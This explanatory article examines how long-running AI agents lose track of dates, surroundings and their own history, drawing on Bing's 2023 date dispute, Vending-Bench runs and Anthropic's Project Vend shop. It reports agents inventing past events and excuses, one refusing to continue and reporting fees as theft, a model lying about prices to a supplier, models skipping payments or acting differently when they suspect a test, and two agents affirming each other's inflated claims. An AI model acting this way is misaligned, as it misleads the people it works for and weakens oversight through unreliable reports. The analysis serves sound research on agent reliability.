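# How AI agents lose track of the date, their surroundings and their own past during long runs

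## What a long-running agent can know about its date, surroundings and past

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, so it can take many steps without a person directing each one. Developers use agents to write software, do research and run small shops, and some runs last for days or months. During long runs, agents sometimes get the date wrong, confuse a simulation with the real world, report things they never did, and make up reasons for what has happened. In the best-known case, a shopkeeping agent at the AI company Anthropic claimed in 2025 to be a person, then explained the claim as an April Fools' prank. Disorientation here means that an agent states or acts on a false belief about the date, its surroundings or its own past actions.

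These errors look less strange once one sees how little an agent has to go on.

### How an agent runs

The model inside an agent does not change while the agent works. Training set its numerical weights using data that end at a date called the training cutoff. Anything new has to reach the model as input, usually text.

The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies that input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI. The scaffold combines the instructions, a list of available tools, a short description of the local environment and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it responds with a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends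 the whole text to the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model gives a final answer.

In this design, the model processes each request independently. An agent at step 41 seems to remember step 40 because the text of step 40 is still in the input.

That text keeps growing, but a model can read only a limited amount at once, called its context window. Bolin measures the window in tokens (words or pieces of words) and notes that it has to hold the model's output as well as its input. Eventually the text no longer fits, and some of it has to be removed. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide that Anthropic publishes for developers, describes three ways to handle this.

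One method is to have a model summarise the conversation and replace it with the summary. The guide tests this on an agent reading eight synthetic review articles on ageing research, about 330,000 tokens in all. A summary of roughly 2,800 tokens replaced everything before it. A search of the summary found all three facts central to the task but none of three figures from the articles' appendix tables. This is more an illustration than a measurement, because the appendix figures were chosen because they were expected to be lost, and a search for the bare string "60" could match a fruit fly's lifespan of 60 to 80 days instead of the intended percentage. Still, the guide describes summaries as "lossy by design", and the model writing one cannot be sure which detail will matter a week later.

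The scaffold can also replace old tool results with short placeholders while keeping the record of each call, so the agent can still see that it opened a file but not what was in it. He considers this one of the safest methods, because the agent can open the file again. But if a tool's answer has changed in the meantime, calling it again won't recover the old result.

An agent can also keep notes, which are text it saves outside the context window and reads again later. Notes matter most when a run stops and restarts, because "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic is quoted saying in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. In He's example, an agent that found notes on four of the eight articles read only the other four, while an agent with an empty notes folder read all eight.

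An agent may have a record of its actions but not of its reasons for them. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. In its documentation for the gpt-oss models, OpenAI tells developers to keep this text during tool calls and drop it after the model gives its final answer. If someone asks an agent set up this way the next day why it did something, the reasoning is no longer in its context.

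### Where each kind of knowledge comes from

The weights contain no clock. An agent can get the date from its instructions, from a tool, or by guessing.

Chat products usually give the model the current date. According to one version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps do this at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes a slot for the date. These prompts do not apply to the API, so developers who build agents with it have to supply the date separately. Even a correct date becomes outdated during a long run. In OpenAI's gpt-oss software, the developer fills in a "conversation start date", but the model sees it labelled "Current date". Unless the scaffold refreshes that line, an agent a week into its run still sees the first day's date.

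Some scaffolds don't give the agent a date. The environment message in Bolin's example contains only the working folder and the type of command shell. An agent with a shell can ask the computer for the time, if something prompts it to. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Time-Aware Agents* that a Codex release of 22 June 2026 added a clock tool and optional time reminders before model requests. These reminders can also mislead, because they use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and Vaughan (2026) warns in *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* of a mismatch with the user's time zone. At 10 p.m. on a summer evening in California, it is already 5 a.m. the next day in UTC, so the agent and the user may mean different days by "today".

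An agent's input may also contain two conflicting dates. In a forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes telling four models to act as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, apparently following a date that OpenAI's interface had inserted, and rated its confidence as high. This is one user's report, but it shows that a model can be confident in a date other than the one the developer intended.

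A model with no date in its input has to guess, and it tends to guess too early because people use it after its training cutoff. It may not know that cutoff either. In another thread, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users report that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff and cited its instructions, but one user could get news from it up to June 2025.

An agent needs a timestamp at each end of an interval to calculate how much time has passed. Without them, two neighbouring entries in its context window look the same whether they are a second or a weekend apart. Vaughan describes minor cases in which a programming agent downloads documentation again thirty seconds after fetching it, or fails to notice that an automated check has been pending for twenty minutes.

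An agent can judge whether its surroundings are real only from its instructions and what its tools return. The research agent in He's test had a tool for reading files, but the tool opened no files and instead returned synthetic articles from the test program's memory, under names such as "mouse_review.md". The agent received the same text that a disk would have delivered, so a smooth run is weak evidence that the surroundings are real. An oddity is also weak evidence of a simulation, because real systems break, repeat themselves and return nonsense too.

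To know its own past, an agent depends on whatever record survives, and that record can be wrong. In one of He's runs, the agent twice called its note-recording tool with no text in the note. The tool's code returns "recorded" for every call, even an empty one. The agent went on to save a full note, but if it had stopped before then, its history would have shown two successful saves even though no text was saved. A different model may also have written the earlier replies in the record, because users can switch models in the middle of a conversation, as Anthropic warns Claude in one of its published prompts.

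### Four forms of disorientation

An agent can be wrong about the date or about how much time has passed. It can treat a test as live or live systems as a test. It can misremember its actions, reporting an email it never sent or denying one it did. It can also invent an explanation for its behaviour or situation that has no basis in what happened. These errors often occur together, since an agent that has the date wrong will soon encounter facts that conflict with it and may invent an explanation for them.

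When a model gets an ordinary fact wrong, such as the lifespan of a killifish, the right figure is in a reference work and may well have been in the training data. But no reference work records whether an agent paid a particular invoice on Tuesday, and the run took place after training ended. The model can only get the answer from the record of the run or from a tool. If both are missing, having more general knowledge doesn't help.

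Chatbots showed the problem before long-running agents did. In February 2023, about a week after Microsoft announced a new chatbot for its search engine Bing, a user asked it where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023), an article in Fortune, describes screenshots of the exchange. Bing replied that the film was not out yet. It correctly gave the day's date as 12 February 2023, but said this was before the film's release on 16 December 2022. It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user pointed to the calendar on a phone, the bot suggested that the phone was faulty, and later demanded an apology. In a fuller quotation in gHacks' *Bing is broken*, the bot cites its access to "the calendar, and the time" as proof. Silicon Republic cautioned that such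 shared conversations were hard to confirm, though several users and news sites had reported similar replies. Microsoft told Fortune that mistakes were to be expected during a preview period.

If the screenshots are genuine, a missing date cannot fully explain the error, because the correct date was in one of the bot's earlier messages and the bot still argued against it. The bot also defended a wrong date by inventing explanations, first for how it knew the date and then for why the user's phone showed a different one.

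An agent that makes a false statement is lying only if it knows the truth and means to mislead, and a transcript shows neither directly. An agent could write the same false sentence, "I have checked with the supplier", for several reasons. A summary may have turned a plan to check into a completed check. The record may have been blank, and the model may have filled it with what usually happens at that stage of an order. Or the agent may have been hiding that it had skipped the step.

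An investigator can check what was in the context window at the time. If the truth was missing, error is the more likely explanation, although an agent can also bluff about something it has no information on. If it was there, the cause remains unclear, as with Bing. The chain of thought would help, but outsiders often can't see it. In Bolin's account, Codex receives the model's reasoning in encrypted form, with only a summary in readable text. Even a complete chain of thought is more text from the same model and may leave out what drove the answer. Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable, because it will answer from whatever record survives and may invent another explanation.

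### A worked example: the order due in three days

Suppose an agent buys stock for a shop. On a Monday it writes in its notes "order placed Monday, due in three days", and the session ends. Five days later, on Saturday, someone restarts it with the same instructions and notes but no clock.

The agent can infer that an earlier session recorded an order and that time has passed since then. If the note is accurate, the order went out on a Monday and the goods were probably due on a Thursday. The Thursday is uncertain because the note has no date. Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *It's High Time*, a survey of how software answers questions about time, point out that a reader has to anchor phrases like "next week" to the date of the document. If the agent wrote the note on Tuesday, "in three days" could just as well mean Friday.

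The agent cannot infer which Monday the note refers to, what day it is now, how long it was switched off, or whether the goods came. It cannot even be sure that "placed" means the supplier accepted the order. Its tools may answer some of these questions. A stock count would show whether the shelf is full, and a dated email would show that today is no earlier than that date. Until it checks, it should treat the delivery's status as unknown.

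The agent's most likely mistake is to carry on as if no time had passed. The note is the newest thing in the context window, so the agent assumes it is still Monday and waits three more days for goods that are already two days late. It could also assume that the three days have passed and the goods have arrived, and start selling stock it doesn't have.

If the agent writes to the supplier on a Saturday, still believing it is Monday, nobody will answer because the office is closed. The silence will seem odd for a working day, and the agent might conclude that the supplier does not exist and the shop is a test. It may then stop chasing a real order that someone has paid for. If the shop had been a test, the agent could have made the opposite mistake and taken a scripted supplier for a real firm.

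A gap in the record is enough to make an agent misremember an action. Suppose the supplier's system had rejected the order, and the scaffold later cleared that result but kept the call. When the agent wrote its note, it would see that it had submitted an order but find no sign that the order had failed. The note "Order placed" would then be false from the start, and the error would carry over into every later session.

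On Saturday afternoon the shop's owner asks why the shelf is empty. The record contains no reason, but a reply that the carrier's van broke down would fit the conversation. If the agent saves that answer, it will appear in the next session's notes with nothing to distinguish it from the true entries. The agent could also invent a detail about itself, such as that it waited at the loading dock on Thursday and nobody came. If it saves that, the next session will start with a note in its own records that places it at a loading dock. If someone then asks the agent what it is, it will have that note as evidence that it has a body.

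## February 2025: agents that misread delivery dates in a simulated vending business

An early experiment on long-running agents produced a real case like the late delivery in the worked example. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, had language models run a simulated vending machine. The job is easy on any one day, but the agent has to keep track of the business for months. The agents tended to fail in the same way, by assuming that goods had arrived on the date they were due.

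### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email. The wholesalers are real companies, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes their replies using facts about each company from the web. Goods reach the agent's storage a few days after an order, and the agent then gets an email saying they have arrived. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the season, the weather and the range of products.

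The main agent cannot physically operate the vending machine, so it sends written instructions to a second agent, which stocks the shelves, collects the cash and sets the prices. Backlund and Petersson meant the second agent to stand in for the people or robots that a software agent would need in the real world. The main agent knows the state of the machine only from the second agent's reports.

Simulated time moves only when the agent uses a tool. Each use advances the clock by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool, and one tool skips to the next morning. Every morning the agent receives a list of what sold and a notice of any new email.

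In most of the experiments, the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens at each step. For anything older, it had a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable database, none with a size limit. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, counting the history resent at every step, and took five to ten hours of real time.

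Backlund and Petersson ran nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI five times each. They also had one person with no prior knowledge of the task do the job for five hours through a chat interface. The score was net worth at the end, calculated as cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. The person finished with $844, ahead of the other seven models. Four of the nine models ended with less, on average, than the $500 they started with. Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 without a single sale, and only three of its five runs made money. These scores are for early 2025 models, and one human attempt doesn't show how much people's results would vary.

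### A due date taken for a delivery

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent ordered stock and received a confirmation email with an expected arrival date. When that date came, the agent treated the goods as already in storage and told the helper to stock the machine. But the agent starts work in the morning, and a delivery can come later in the day. The helper returned an error because the goods were not there.

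At this point the agent could easily have recovered. It had the current date right, and its order was on the way. Its mistake was to treat the expected delivery date as a record that the order had arrived. The lack of an arrival email was evidence that it had not, but the agent had to notice that the email was missing, whereas it could simply read the expected date.

The agent could have caught its mistake from the helper's error, since goods missing on the morning they are due have probably just not arrived yet. But it was already sure that they had arrived, so it concluded that the vending system had failed. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have waited for the arrival email or checked the inventory later.

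Waiting also looked dangerous to the agent because it had misread a rule. It believed the business would fail after ten days without sales, but the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. By its own count it still had $476, enough to pay the daily fee for 238 days. It appealed to a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, reported the next fees to the FBI as theft and refused to continue.

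The agent also falsely believed that it had closed the business. None of the tools that Backlund and Petersson describe can do that. The agent had sent emails announcing a closure, and from then on it treated the closure as a fact and dated it 15 February 2025. When the $2 fee continued, the agent kept its belief and explained the fee as a crime, much as the Bing chatbot had kept its wrong year and blamed the user's phone.

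Other models misread deliveries too. In its worst run, o3-mini mistook goods in transit for delivered goods and tried to find someone to fix the problem. Later it wrote that it was "Advancing the simulation to the next day", but it typed this as ordinary text instead of calling the tool, so the day did not advance. It failed to call a tool for about 1,300 messages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did not understand that its orders had yet to arrive, and wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

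Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, made the opposite mistake. It checked the inventory once, before its order arrived, and decided that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. The check was accurate at the time, but the agent kept relying on it long after the goods had arrived. It was still demanding a refund after 77 days of fees.

Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one case. It declared its business a failure by message 245 and did little useful work for hundreds of messages. Around message 1,081 it looked again at an old delivery email and noticed from the date that the email had arrived after its failed attempt to restock. By comparing the two times, it worked out what had gone wrong, then restocked the machine and made some sales. Before it recovered, its mistaken belief about the delivery had led it to ask whether it was "just a collection of algorithms",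 and it had begun to narrate its own actions as a story. It did not claim to be anything other than software.

Backlund and Petersson write that the models usually fail because of this kind of misreading. They support this with excerpts from individual runs but do not count how many runs failed this way.

### Whether a full context window was to blame

Backlund and Petersson inferred that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns. For each model, they compared the average simulated day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token window became full. They reasoned that if growing input were breaking the agents, sales should collapse while the window was still filling. On average, Sonnet's window was full by day 51, and its sales stopped on day 102. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two averages was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1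 means a perfect one.

The correlation only weakly supports that. It rests on nine averages, one of which is an outlier. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its window didn't fill until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's figures may also rest on less data. Its average and lowest net worth are both $273.70, and its average and lowest sales are both 118 units, which would be unlikely across five separate runs.

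Even a correlation of 0.81 would not prove that memory was the cause. A model that writes little per simulated day fills its window later and also gets through more days before the 2,000-message limit, which alone could make the two numbers rise together.

A second experiment provides better evidence against lost text as the main cause of the failures. It tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. If the agents were failing because they had lost old text, more room should have helped. The experiment covered only one model, with five runs per setting, and results varied a lot between runs.

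Both tests concern how much text the model can see, but a record can fail for other reasons. In the delivery error, the agent still had the due date and acted on it. It had no record of the arrival because the goods had not arrived. Haiku's record was out of date. Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never read one back, although Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing itself may have helped it reason.

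So the paper is probably right that a full window did not cause the first mistake, but it may help explain why agents seldom recovered. Once the window is full, each new message pushes out the oldest text, and much of the new text is the agent's own. After dozens of alarmed emails, the window could contain many claims of a system failure but no longer include the original order confirmation. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped between 2 and 51 days after the window filled, which fits this kind of gradual loss but does not establish it. A more direct test would be to restart a derailed run many times from the first error, with and without the agent's later claims in view.

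*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of an online retail business, treats long input and lost text as separate problems. It cites research showing that models perform worse well before their context windows are full. It adds that removed text "leaves nothing behind", so it also lets the agent keep notes.

### Vending-Bench 2 and newer models

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, an agent runs the vending machine for 365 simulated days and is scored on the money in its account at the end. Deliveries can be late and suppliers may cheat or go out of business, so an expected delivery date is even weaker evidence that goods have arrived than it was in the original benchmark. Customers can also demand refunds, and agents have better tools for notes and reminders.

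The instructions give the agent the name Charles Paxton and a home office in San Francisco, but they also state that it is an AI agent. An agent signing an email with a human name, as Haiku did with "John Johnson" in 2025, is therefore poor evidence that it mistakes itself for a person.

Scores rose quickly during 2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515 on Andon Labs' leaderboard. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item based partly on an Andon Labs post. These figures can't be compared with those from 2025 because the run length and the scoring both changed. It is more useful to compare how steadily the agents work. In the first version,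 every model used its tools much less after about 120 days, whereas Andon Labs reports that the best models now keep a consistent pace all year.

A bank balance cannot show whether agents still misread delivery dates, because an agent that misreads a due date, checks again in the afternoon and carries on would lose almost nothing. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending agents, notes more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. *MerchantBench* (2026) also runs for 365 simulated days, in an online shop built from 98,843 real product records. It simulates individual orders, so an agent might confuse goods due with goods received, but the benchmark's stated aim is to test coherence over the whole run, not this error specifically.

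Related errors have continued. In one Vending-Bench 2 run, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, attributed this to the model having "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers".

Models also "misremember prices all the time", according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The company therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had supplied it "for months" at certain prices. The prices were a lie, because the model had multiplied the real ones by about 0.79 and its reasoning shows it working out figures to present. Its relationship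 with the distributor had lasted about three weeks. The reasoning that Andon Labs quotes does not mention the duration, so "months" could have been part of the lie or a mistake about elapsed time.

Newer models have also begun to treat the business as a simulation. In 2025, o3-mini used the word "simulation" in its messages, though it could have come from the instructions. In 2026, Andon Labs researchers thought Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, according to a report carried by Radio Royal. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, one of the company's posts, describes that model as often aware that it is in one. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

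According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 went further and recalled from the research paper that each product had a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales. Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe the same three values, so the model had probably seen the paper, or an account of it, in training. The model suspected a set-up when a supplier closed. It also thought customer complaints were test questions and doubted that its trading partners were real. It finished twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to caution, and the model also bargained weakly and had trouble with its memory.

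Fable 5.2 was right that it was in a simulation, so it was not disoriented in believing this. But it reacted to setbacks much as the 2025 agents did. Sonnet concluded from missing goods that the system was broken. Although real suppliers also close, Fable 5.2 treated a supplier's closure as evidence of a trap.

Awareness of being tested also appears outside the vending simulation. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts from an automated audit showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior.

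In slides for a 2026 talk, Andon Labs suggested making the simulations more realistic or testing agents in the real world, according to a summary from AI Engineer (2026). The company had started real-world testing long before the talk. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines controlled by AI agents.

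## March and April 2025: the shopkeeping agent that said it was a person

In March 2025, Andon Labs moved its vending business from a simulation to a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Less than three weeks later, the agent running the shop referred to a conversation that had never happened. By the next morning, it was telling customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*, is the main account of the episode, and journalists have since added some details.

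### The shop and its instructions

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets on top of it and an iPad for checkout. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and staff called it Claudius. In Latent Space's *Reality* (2026), a podcast interview, Backlund and Petersson recall building the first version in about three days. They used almost the same code as Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated parts.

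Claudius could search the web, set prices, exchange messages with customers, write emails and keep notes. It needed the notes because the full history of the shop would not fit in its context window. The founders' account suggests but does not confirm that the shop's software dropped old messages, as Vending-Bench did. If so, Claudius knew about its first weeks mainly from its notes.

Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main problems of this phase. For instance, after an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced a plan to drop discount codes, then offered them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

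The agent's instructions open with "You are the owner of a vending machine". They give it a name, an email address and a "home office" at a street address, where it also keeps its stock. These details would suit a human shopkeeper, which may have made it easier for a false memory to turn into a claim to be a person. But a later line reads "You are a digital agent", followed by a note that people at Andon Labs can do physical work for an hourly fee. This line was probably in the context window throughout the episode, so the agent had the information that it was software.

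The experimenters did mislead the agent about other things. They told it that it was emailing customers, but the messages went through Slack, a workplace chat service. Its email tool could not send real emails. When it wrote to wholesalers, Andon Labs staff played the wholesalers without telling it. The fridge, the money and the customers were real, but much of the agent's correspondence was staged, so it would have been partly right to suspect its business partners.

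### 31 March: the conversation with "Sarah"

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. Claudius was wrong about both its own past and the staff of its main business partner. The claim was plausible, since a shop that relies on Andon Labs to fill its shelves would normally discuss restocking with someone there, and it did not require the agent to have a body.

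A real Andon Labs employee then pointed out the mistake. Claudius treated the correction as bad behaviour by a contractor and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". It could not have done so, because Andon Labs was acting as every wholesaler the agent could write to.

The exchanges continued overnight. Anthropic reports that the agent claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

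*What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article about Anthropic, describes more of the argument that led up to this claim. Several customers had complained about orders that never came. Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee who was supposed to be helping. It threatened to change providers and said it had phoned the company's main office to complain. Backlund replied that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that Andon Labs did not have a main office. Claudius answered that it distinctly recalled appearing in person at the company's headquarters, at 742 Evergreen Terrace.

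The two accounts probably describe the same argument, because both include a threat to change provider followed by the visit to Evergreen Terrace. Matching them takes some guesswork, since Lewis-Kraus mentions neither Sarah nor the date, and Anthropic's report doesn't mention a phone call.

If they do, the agent defended one false report of its own actions with another. It said it had phoned the office, but Anthropic's list of its tools includes no telephone. When Backlund said there was no office to phone, the agent gave an address for it and said it had been there.

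Claudius's claim that it had visited a house to sign a contract also implied that it had a body, as did the invented wait at a loading dock in the worked example of the late delivery. At this point Claudius was still arguing about its dealings with a contractor, and the body was only a detail of its story. Anthropic writes that after the claim about the visit, the agent seemed to "snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human". This order of events is consistent with the false memory leading to the identity claim, but a single case cannot show that it did.

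### 1 April: the blazer, the tie and the date

On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It was now explicitly claiming to be a person, to people who had no part in its argument with Andon Labs.

Some messages went beyond promises and claimed that the agent was already there. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a screenshot of a Slack message to someone named Connor, in which the agent said it was at the vending machine and described its outfit. In an interview with CBS News, Logan Graham of Anthropic recalled a similar reply to an employee who had asked about an order. The agent more or less invited the employee to come down to the eighth floor and look for the blazer and tie. The agent had a false belief about its present surroundings, which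 anyone in the office could have checked by walking over.

Accounts differ on when the agent promised to come to the shop. *This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes a retelling in which the agent said it would come "the next day" to answer questions. The retelling gives the agent's frustration with its slow human partners as the cause. Anthropic, which ran the shop, dates the promise to 1 April and gives no such cause.

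Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or make a delivery. Anthropic says Claudius then became alarmed by the confusion over its identity and tried to send many emails to the company's security team, rather than citing another memory of having a body. The emails suggest that it mistook the contradiction for a security problem, much as the simulated shopkeeper in Vending-Bench had mistaken its daily fee for a crime. Its instructions called it a digital agent, which would have been enough to settle the question.

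Claudius then correctly identified the day as April Fools' Day, though it is unclear how. The excerpt of its instructions that Anthropic published contains no date. According to The Decoder, the agent came up with its explanation only when 1 April was mentioned, which would mean that the date came from outside.

Its notes then described a meeting in which Anthropic's security team told the agent that someone had modified it, as an April Fools' joke, to believe it was a real person. No such meeting took place, and nobody at Anthropic had played such a joke. The agent had again misremembered its own past, and this time the false memory included an invented explanation of its behaviour.

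Claudius gave this explanation to the employees, who were baffled by it. Claudius then went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be a person.

### How the right date supported a false explanation

Claudius had been telling people that it had a body, but that morning it was software according to both the employees and its own instructions. It could have concluded that it had made a mistake going back at least as far as Sarah. The story about a prank explained the contradiction without requiring it to admit an error. If someone had changed what the agent believed, its earlier claims were sincere and not its fault, and it could drop them once the joke was over.

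In mid-March, Claudius would have needed a different excuse. The Bing chatbot and the simulated shopkeepers had based their explanations on mistakes about dates, but Claudius had the correct date and used it to make a false account of its past more believable. A clock in the scaffold would not have prevented this error and might even have helped Claudius find the excuse sooner.

Claudius gave the invented meeting as the source of the explanation. It had just been trying to reach the security team, so a meeting with them was a natural next event. Its earlier inventions were also ordinary events for a business, since shops talk to the people who restock them, unhappy clients phone the office, and business partners sign contracts. The model may have been filling gaps in its record with what usually happens at such points, though no one has tested this on the recorded run.

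It is hard to say whether the agent was lying. It wrote the story in notes that it kept for its own later use, where it would have had little reason to deceive itself. But a model can write its notes in the same role that it plays for customers. The agent's chain of thought might have shown whether it was working out a cover story, but the report quotes none from the episode.

The recovery was also only partial. Claudius was right again about what it was, but it now had a false explanation for its earlier mistake. Like the contract signing, the meeting with security never happened. Anthropic does not say whether anyone removed the note. If the note stayed, the agent would later have read that security staff had confirmed that its beliefs were tampered with, and it could have used that as an excuse for its next mistake.

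### Possible triggers

Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. It notes that parts of the set-up were "somewhat deceptive" and that Claudius had discovered some of the deception, including that the supposed emails were going through Slack.

That discovery could have made the agent less willing to believe the staff when they told it that Sarah did not exist. But the discovery cannot explain why the trouble began on 31 March, because the set-up had been deceptive since the shop opened and the report does not give the date when the agent noticed. Distrust of other people also does not explain well why the agent claimed to own a blazer.

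The length of the run may also have contributed. The Decoder describes a chart of the shop's net worth from 13 March to 17 April, which makes 31 March day 19 of 36. Anthropic presents the episode as an example of how unpredictable models can be with long contexts. In the Latent Space interview, one of the founders says the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench was, more or less, that very full context windows crashed the models. That is in tension with their 2025 paper, which inferred that memory limits were not the cause.

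Anthropic does not say how full the real shop's context window was on 31 March. A long run alone cannot be enough to cause such an episode, because the shop operated for at least another sixteen days and the report describes no relapse.

The date might also have prompted the episode, as well as supplying an excuse for it. Language models are trained on many accounts of April Fools' pranks, so seeing the date could have led the agent to start playing an absurd part, then stop once the joke had run its course. A two-day episode falling at random within those 36 days would include 1 April only about 6% of the time. This figure deserves some caution, since people noticed the coincidence before calculating the odds.

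Anthropic says that no part of the episode was an April Fools' joke, and the timing mostly supports this. Claudius brought up Sarah on the afternoon of 31 March, before the date could have prompted a joke. However, 1 April in UTC begins at 5 p.m. on 31 March in San Francisco. If the agent's clock was set to UTC, it may already have shown 1 April when Claudius made the overnight claim about Evergreen Terrace. The mention of Sarah would still be hard to explain this way unless it came after 5 p.m.

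Someone with the full record could test the idea by restarting the agent many times from the afternoon of 31 March, with the real date in some runs and an ordinary date in others. If the agent claimed to be a person about equally often under both dates, the date was probably not the trigger. Starting some runs before the remark about Sarah and others after it would show how much the agent's claim depended on that first false memory. Anthropic's report describes no such test.

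Anthropic says it would not claim from this one example that the future economy will be full of agents with identity crises. One episode in one shop is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and customers who kept trying to make the agent misbehave were not typical. Anthropic worries that such behaviour could distress the people who work with an agent. It adds that many agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons, so one odd failure could spread through several businesses.

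### Phase two

Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes what changed afterwards. The agent moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It gained a customer database for tracking orders, suppliers and deliveries, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and a tool for setting itself reminders. Anthropic and Andon Labs adjusted the system throughout, and according to the report there was no clean break between the phases.

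Some of these changes gave the agent better records of its past. In phase one, a single agent had to jump between many Slack conversations. According to the founders in the Latent Space interview, the second version ran parallel branches of the agent, each with a separate context for its own conversation and some memory shared between them. This should make it harder to mix up two customers, but it could also leave one branch without a record of what another had promised, depending on what they share.

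Anthropic counts making Claudius follow set procedures among the most effective changes. Earlier, Claudius had tended to answer a product request with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In phase two, its instructions made it check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic. The report does not mention a similar rule for claims about past conversations, but requiring Claudius to find a message before citing it might have stopped the argument about Sarah at the start.

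The December report mentions the blazer episode and describes no second case in which the agent claimed to be human. CBS News almost certainly described the same event in November 2025, since the blazer and red tie in its story match the April message. The episode could sound recent in that story because CBS introduced it by saying that Claudius "still occasionally" hallucinates.

No repeat has been reported, which is encouraging but does not show that the changes fixed the problem. The first phase had produced only one episode, so a later stretch without one could be luck. The model, the tools and the instructions all changed, so if the risk did fall, any of them could be the reason.

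Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour announced that in 12 hours and 47 minutes the business had gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". The report lists shops in San Francisco, New York and London, which are on two continents. Claudius repeated the claims as confirmation and added that 27 notes documented the journey.

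In the messages that Anthropic quotes, neither agent claims to be a person, but the two endorse each other's account of events without checking it. Anthropic eventually stopped the nightly rambling with firmer instructions. One of the founders suggests in the Latent Space interview that, after hours of rambling, the agents' own messages fill the context and leave little from the outside world. This explanation fits the episode of 31 March less well, because Claudius spent that night arguing with people who told it that it was wrong.

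People also convinced the agent of things that weren't true. The founders told Latent Space that when Claudius held a vote on a name for the new manager, one employee convinced it that he was in touch with Apple's chief executive and that every Apple employee had backed his suggestion, which gave the name about 164,000 votes. Another employee, Mihir, eventually won the vote, and Claudius announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive. The founders say Mihir resigned the next day, while Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control.

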